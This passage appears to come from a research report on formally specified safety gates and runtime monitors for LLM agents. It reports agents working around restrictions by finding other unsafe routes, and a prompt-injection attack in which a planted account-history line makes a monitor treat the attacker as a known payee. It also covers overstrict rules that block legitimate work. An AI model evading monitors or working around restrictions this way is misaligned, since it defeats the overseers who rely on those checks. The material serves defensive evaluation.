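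The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate who the patient is and get the user's confirmation before it writes. Both test the same flag, `pending_write_confirmed`. If the recorded runs had no way to include a confirmation, these rules would have blocked every write whatever the agent did.

That would be true of the original benchmark, where the agent of Jiang and colleagues could only send a read request, send a write request or finish, so no user could reply. Mondl and colleagues describe the runs as coming from the original dataset, but the three sets of tools match the later reruns in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. In those reruns, a language model played the user and could answer, and the agent had the full rulebook in its prompt. Confirmation was therefore possible, and it apparently happened, because six runs with writes got past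 the policy, and the confirmation rule blocks any write while the flag is false.

Some confirmations may still have gone unrecorded. The flag requires the assistant to restate the patient's record number and date of birth, while the rulebook seems to accept a name and date of birth. An earlier version of the hand-coding study, Hong, She and colleagues' *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents* (2026), describes confirmation steps built into the agent's code for two other benchmarks. If the medical runs handled any confirmations that way, a program searching the conversation could have missed them. The published counts don't show how many of the 416 firings were real violations, so someone would have to read a sample of the blocked writes to estimate the number.

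Other rules are too strict regardless of the recordings. The rulebook tells the agent to stop after a tool error, report it and propose safe next steps. The written rule presumably lets work resume once the user agrees to a next step, but the Cedar version forbids every tool call while `last_tool_error` is true. It fired 346 times. If only a new tool result can clear the flag, one mistyped argument would disable all tools for the rest of a live session.

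Two rules also clash over the priority of an order. A rule from the rulebook forbids "stat" (immediate) priority unless the user asked for urgency, while one from the server code forbids every priority except "stat". For a routine order, the agent can satisfy both only by leaving the priority out. A search for contradictions would miss this, because urgent orders can satisfy both rules. These examples make it likely that the policy would obstruct legitimate work, even if much of what it blocked was a real violation.

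### Trusting the translator

One objection is that translation only shifts the company's trust from whoever wrote the gate to the person or model that translates the rules.

The usual reply is that people can check small statements more easily than code. AutoCedar's reviewers approve one short sentence at a time, and MENTOR stores each formula with the sentence it came from. Greenman and colleagues found that people misread formulas about half as often as they miswrote them, which gives the reply some support, although the two tasks used different questions. Mondl and colleagues' policy supports it too. Every rule has a short description and a source, so a reviewer can find the clash over priorities by reading two rules of a few lines each, which is much faster than finding it in the server code.

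However, a short rule is easy to check only if its terms are also easy to check. The confirmation rule tests a single flag, which a separate program sets by searching the conversation. A reviewer must also read that program to know what counts as a confirmation.

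## Where a correct gate still falls short of the intended safety

Suppose the release company has checked every formula and every program that sets a flag, and a synthesis program has generated a gate that provably enforces the rules. To conclude that the assistant won't cause the harm the company is worried about, the company needs five premises:

1. Every such harm passes through an action that the gate can stop.
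2. The gate has a true record of the facts that matter about those actions.
3. A formula over the recorded facts can separate the harmful patterns from the harmless ones.
4. The specification includes all the harmful patterns.
5. The gate implements the specification.

Synthesis establishes only the last premise. A translation error makes the fourth false, because the specification then lacks the pattern the company meant. A specification can also be incomplete when every translation is correct.

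### Harm that doesn't pass through the gate

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a gate correct for PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. The proof assumes the model may return any action, so it holds however capable or hostile the model is. The verified program lets the agent read files only in its workspace, call only tools on a fixed list, and take only a limited number of steps.

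The proof assumes that the agent can affect the outside world only through this program. Moon and Varshney warn that the guarantee gets weaker as the permitted actions get broader. If a permitted tool is a general shell, the gate guarantees little more than that the agent used the shell. The company can fix this by putting the shell in a sandbox and keeping the release service's password out of the sandbox.

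Isolation doesn't help when the harm comes from what the agent tells its user. Suppose a customer's engineer asks the assistant whether it is safe to install version 2.4 without a backup. The assistant says yes, the installation fails, and the customer loses a month of orders. The assistant called no tool, and R1 to R4 all hold. Moon and Varshney place truthfulness and manipulation outside the scope of their method for this reason.

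Such cases make up much of R-Judge, a collection of 571 recorded agent sessions that people labelled safe or unsafe. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) ran temporal rules over these sessions and flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe ones and 16.3% of the safe ones. In most of the unsafe sessions, the harm was in the text, such as misinformation or unsafe advice. Most of the attacks that ContrAgent missed also involved no malicious tool call.

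A company can treat every reply as an action by sending it through the gate as `reply(text)`. The gate could then block the advice about the backup, but only if a rule distinguished bad advice from good.

### Five rules replayed on recorded attacks

The main experiment by Kekatos and colleagues tested whether recorded sessions contain the facts that temporal rules need. They wrote five general rules in a temporal logic with variables and time limits. Each rule requires an earlier approval for one kind of risky action: destroying data, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. The first rule is:

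`for every a: G(destructive(a) → O approved(a))`

A program sorted the tools into these kinds by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in their names. The researchers then replayed 1,931 successful attacks and 123 harmless sessions from AgentDojo, in which GPT-4o had no defence against prompt injection. The table gives the percentage in which at least one rule fired.

| Domain | Successful attacks | Harmless sessions |
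|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4 | 79.2 |
| Slack | 63.9 | 15.4 |
| Workspace | 62.9 | 21.7 |
| Travel | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| All | 70.1 | 29.3 |

Kekatos and colleagues also ran the rules on STAC, a set of 483 attacks that combine harmless-looking calls into something harmful. Four monitors fired on exactly the same 347 attacks (71.8%). One of them has a machine-checked proof of correctness, and another team had independently built one with a different algorithm. It was therefore about as certain as anyone could make it that the gate implemented the specification, so the monitor was not at fault.

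The false alarms came from missing approvals. None of the 6,899 GPT-4o sessions in AgentDojo contains an approval, so `O approved(a)` is always false and the first rule becomes a ban on destructive actions. In banking, both the attacks and the legitimate tasks involve moving money, so the rules fired on most sessions of both kinds. A list of forbidden words would have given the same verdicts.

AgentDojo could not have recorded approvals, because its simulated user sends one message at the start and never gets a turn to answer a proposal. Users can reply in STAC, but only 3 of the 483 sessions contain a permission before the harmful step. In 52.5% of τ-bench's 1,980 recorded customer-service sessions, the user explicitly gives permission before the agent changes anything. But τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how well the rules would detect them. AgentDojo,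 STAC and R-Judge also lack timestamps, so they can't be used to test a rule such as "within the last hour".

The 29.3% figure is therefore a poor forecast for the release company, whose approval service can record every decision. It is closer to an estimate of how many harmless sessions would need at least one approval under rules this general. In banking, about four in five harmless sessions would need one, and people who see that many requests tend to stop reading them.

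### Records that an attacker can write

AgentDojo does record some useful facts, such as who has sent or received money. Kekatos and colleagues used them to replace the general rule about money with a more precise one, which allows a transfer only to an account that appears earlier in the session as a sender or recipient:

`for every p: G(transfer(p) → O known_payee(p))`

On its own, the general rule fired in 79.2% of successful banking attacks and 44% of harmless banking sessions. The precise rule fired in 70% and 24%, respectively. This test had only 25 harmless sessions, so the drop in false alarms comes from five verdicts. But across 700 harmless banking sessions with many different models, the precise rule removed 75 false alarms, which is too many to be chance. Temporal rules can evidently do better than a list of forbidden words when the record contains the facts the rules refer to.

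To attack the record, the researchers then added one line to the text the agent had read, formatted as an account history, with the attacker's account as a recipient. In 94% of the 403 attacks that the precise rule had caught, the monitor now counted the attacker as a known payee and raised no alert. A similar rule about email recipients failed in 99% of 203 attacks. The same information in an ordinary sentence had no effect, because the monitor accepted text as part of the record based on its format.

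In the repaired version, an account counts as known only if it appears in the response to a lookup that the agent itself made. The planted line then never worked, and the rule caught the same attacks and raised the same false alarms as before. In sessions without a planted line, the two versions gave identical verdicts, so a company that tested its gate only on ordinary work couldn't tell which version it had. The repair fails if an attacker controls the account service, because the service can then answer the agent's lookup with false records, which the gate accepts.

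Records can also be wrong without an attacker. An early version of the researchers' program searched tool names for "ack", short for acknowledgement, and counted a match as an approval. The name `invite_user_to_slack` contains "ack", so once an agent had used that tool, the program treated every later action in the session as approved. After the correction, detection in the Slack sessions rose from 40.3% to 63.9%.

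Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for every event:

| Question | Fields |
|---|---|
| What happened? | tool, action, object, recipient |
| Who acted, and when? | actor, session ID, timestamp |
| Where did the data and the permission come from? | source, trust domain, approval ID |
| What changed? | state before, state after |

The program that runs the agent has all of this information when a tool call happens, so recording it takes little extra work. For R1, the approval ID would link each publication to one decision by a person. The trust domain would show whether the approval came from the approval service or from a web page the agent had read. The company still has to make sure that only the approval service can write an approval ID, and that the person gets a chance to answer.

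### A customer described in a commit message

Complete and truthful records don't always help. Suppose the assistant reads the customer export and then saves its fix to the code repository with the message "Fix rounding error for the Leeds bank that renewed in March." The message copies nothing from the export word for word, but people in the industry could work out who the customer is. R4 forbids the message because it is derived from the export.

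*Agents as Software* (2026) states the general limit that two agents indistinguishable in the chosen vocabulary of events satisfy the same properties. If the gate records only that the assistant committed a file, the session looks the same as one with the message "Fix rounding error in invoices", and every formula evaluates to the same result for both. Recording the full message distinguishes the sessions, but a formula about its characters would have to cover every way of describing a customer.

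Labels like those in FIDES avoid the need to understand the message, but they would block the message about invoices as well as the one about the Leeds bank, so the assistant couldn't describe its own work.

Alternatively, a model can judge the meaning, and the gate can treat its answer as fact. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) do this in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, where the agent must attach to every tool call a machine-checkable proof that the call complies with a contract. A program outside the agent checks the proof before the call runs. In their example, a travel agency's agent arranges a three-night trip for a family, using hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. No formula defines a good hotel, so the family and the agency agree in advance on a model and a prompt, and the resulting rating counts as true. When the agent tries to book a partner hotel that pays the agency commission, the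 model rates it 5, so no valid proof exists. Asking again returns the recorded rating.

The release company could add a fact `identifies_customer(m)` in the same way and require `G(commit(m) → ¬identifies_customer(m))`. A synthesized gate would enforce this formula perfectly, but its guarantee would cover only the judge's verdicts. If the judge doesn't recognize the Leeds bank in the message, the message goes out. Using a judge is still probably the best available compromise for the commit message, since it can read both the message and the export, and the question is fairly narrow.

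The gate works less well for the advice about the backup, because whether that advice is harmful can depend on many facts outside the text, such as whether this particular installation will fail. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue strongly for formal guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, yet they use harmful advice as their example of a specification that is hard to write. A rule against giving advice the model believes is harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

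### Requirements that nobody wrote down

The travel contract also has a gap. Its formal goal requires a hotel booking for each of the three nights and a granted visa, but it doesn't require the hotels to be in the same city, which a human travel agent would understand without having it in writing. The agency's agent could book a different city every night, prove that the goal holds, and collect its €300 fee. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement can't repair an agreement whose terms are wrong.

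The release rules have a similar gap because the description of `rollback` lists only the effect its author had in mind. Suppose version 2.5 converts the customer database to a new format when it starts. The check fails, a person approves the rollback, and the assistant restores version 2.4, which can't read the new format. The service is down, even though every rule holds and the situation counts as settled in the release game.

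In STAC, 136 of the 483 attacks (28%) ended with an action that none of the five general rules covered, such as changing a spam filter or a calendar entry. Missing rules were also the main reason ContrAgent failed to detect some unsafe runs.

Blocking a list of unsafe routes may also push the agent towards unsafe routes that aren't on the list. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study on τ-bench in which a gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models sometimes work around a restriction instead of stopping.

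A rule can even be on the list and check nothing. Moon and Varshney had language models write specifications from a template of safety rules. One of their test agents answered questions from retrieved documents, and the template had no field for its sensitive actions. When the model writing the specification could read the agent's code, it left the corresponding record empty. A rule about every entry in an empty record is always true, so the proof succeeded. The specification also passed three automatic quality checks, one of which was supposed to catch empty rules. When the model couldn't read the code, it used the closest field in the template instead, so the rule wasn't empty. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that each record can contain something.

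If the rules listed allowed actions instead of forbidden ones, as capabilities do, they would block a spam-filter change that the task doesn't need. They wouldn't prevent the failed rollback, because the company deliberately allowed rollbacks.

Rules about results can cover more than rules about actions. The travel contract's €2,000 limit on total spending covers every combination of bookings and fees, including ones nobody thought of. The release company could likewise require that the service still answer customers at the end of every session, which would cover the database problem and many others. But to generate a gate for that requirement, a program would need a model of how each action affects the running service, including the database.

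### How far specifications can reach

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach to the outside world. They propose using a world model that describes the effects of an AI system's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that either proves the system meets the specification or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't. They rank specifications by how much safety each would provide, from no specification (level 0) to one that captures everything people might want in every context (level 7). R1 to R4 are at level 3 because they are hand-written rules for limited properties. A formula that relies on a model's judgement, such as the one with `identifies_customer`, is at level 4.

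*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) objects that a world model only moves the problem, since someone then has to show that the model matches the world. The talk recommends spending the time directly on what could go wrong and why. Its main example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should prove their output safe for people. Biologists don't yet know enough about the human body to specify what such a proof would have to show.

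Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can leave out a great deal as long as its errors are on the safe side. For example, a program could rule out human infection by a virus without simulating a human body. It could compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus's genetic sequence if any pair might let the virus in. This would also reject some useful gene therapies. Tether makes the same kind of tradeoff when it assumes that a script copied everything it read.

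The two sides disagree most about whether such an approximation can be safe and still allow enough useful work. A critic who had attended the workshop behind the original paper dismissed the idea in a comment on Ammann's reply. The critic also complained, fairly, that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but near-future AI in general when they explain why it is needed. Ammann concedes in the reply that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open, and names electrical grids and supply chains as better candidates. So neither side expects a proof that would have stopped the advice about the backup.

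Even in a suitable domain, the model can be wrong. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) points out that a system can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if its model of the world is badly mistaken. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least puts them where people can inspect them. The guarantee can also include the uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering *n* steps gives a probability of at least

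`(1 − ε)ⁿ`

that the real system complies. With ε at 0.1%, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. A company would need a very accurate model to get a useful guarantee for a long session. Ammann's reply suggests verifying only the next few steps and switching to a simple backup controller before the system reaches a state from which it can't recover.

Other critics have proved impossibility theorems. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that no algorithm can always predict whether an agent with a general-purpose computer will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If memory and running time are limited, such an algorithm exists, but the problem is PSPACE-complete. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that any fixed verifier that never certifies a violation must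 fail to certify some sufficiently complex compliant cases. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states a similar limit for gates on agents.

These theorems rule out a gate that allows everything safe and blocks everything unsafe. A gate can still block everything unsafe if it also blocks whatever it can't classify, but it will then refuse some safe work. High worst-case complexity doesn't rule out a practical gate either, since AWS's Zelkova solves a PSPACE-complete problem, usually in a fraction of a second. Franco and Gershenson also show that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together, as in Spera's telephone company, so a company can't ensure that its agents are safe together just by guaranteeing that each one is safe.

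ARIA, a British research funding agency, has tested these ideas since 2024 in a programme called Safeguarded AI, directed first by Dalrymple and later by Ammann. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verifiable gatekeepers. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had cancelled a plan to fund specialized AI models because general models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the necessary skills.

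Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* reports that, as of May 2026, the programme's £18 million for specialized models goes to tools for writing and checking formal models instead, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. The document cites as evidence an earlier American programme in which verified components withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

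Proofs have become much easier to produce, as the advocates expected, and language models wrote them for both PocketFlow's gate and Tether's policy. But the programme now starts with software, where Hatfield-Dodds already favoured formal methods, and leaves power grids and medical devices for later. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the programme is therefore developing ways to show human reviewers a specification's edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions before they approve it.
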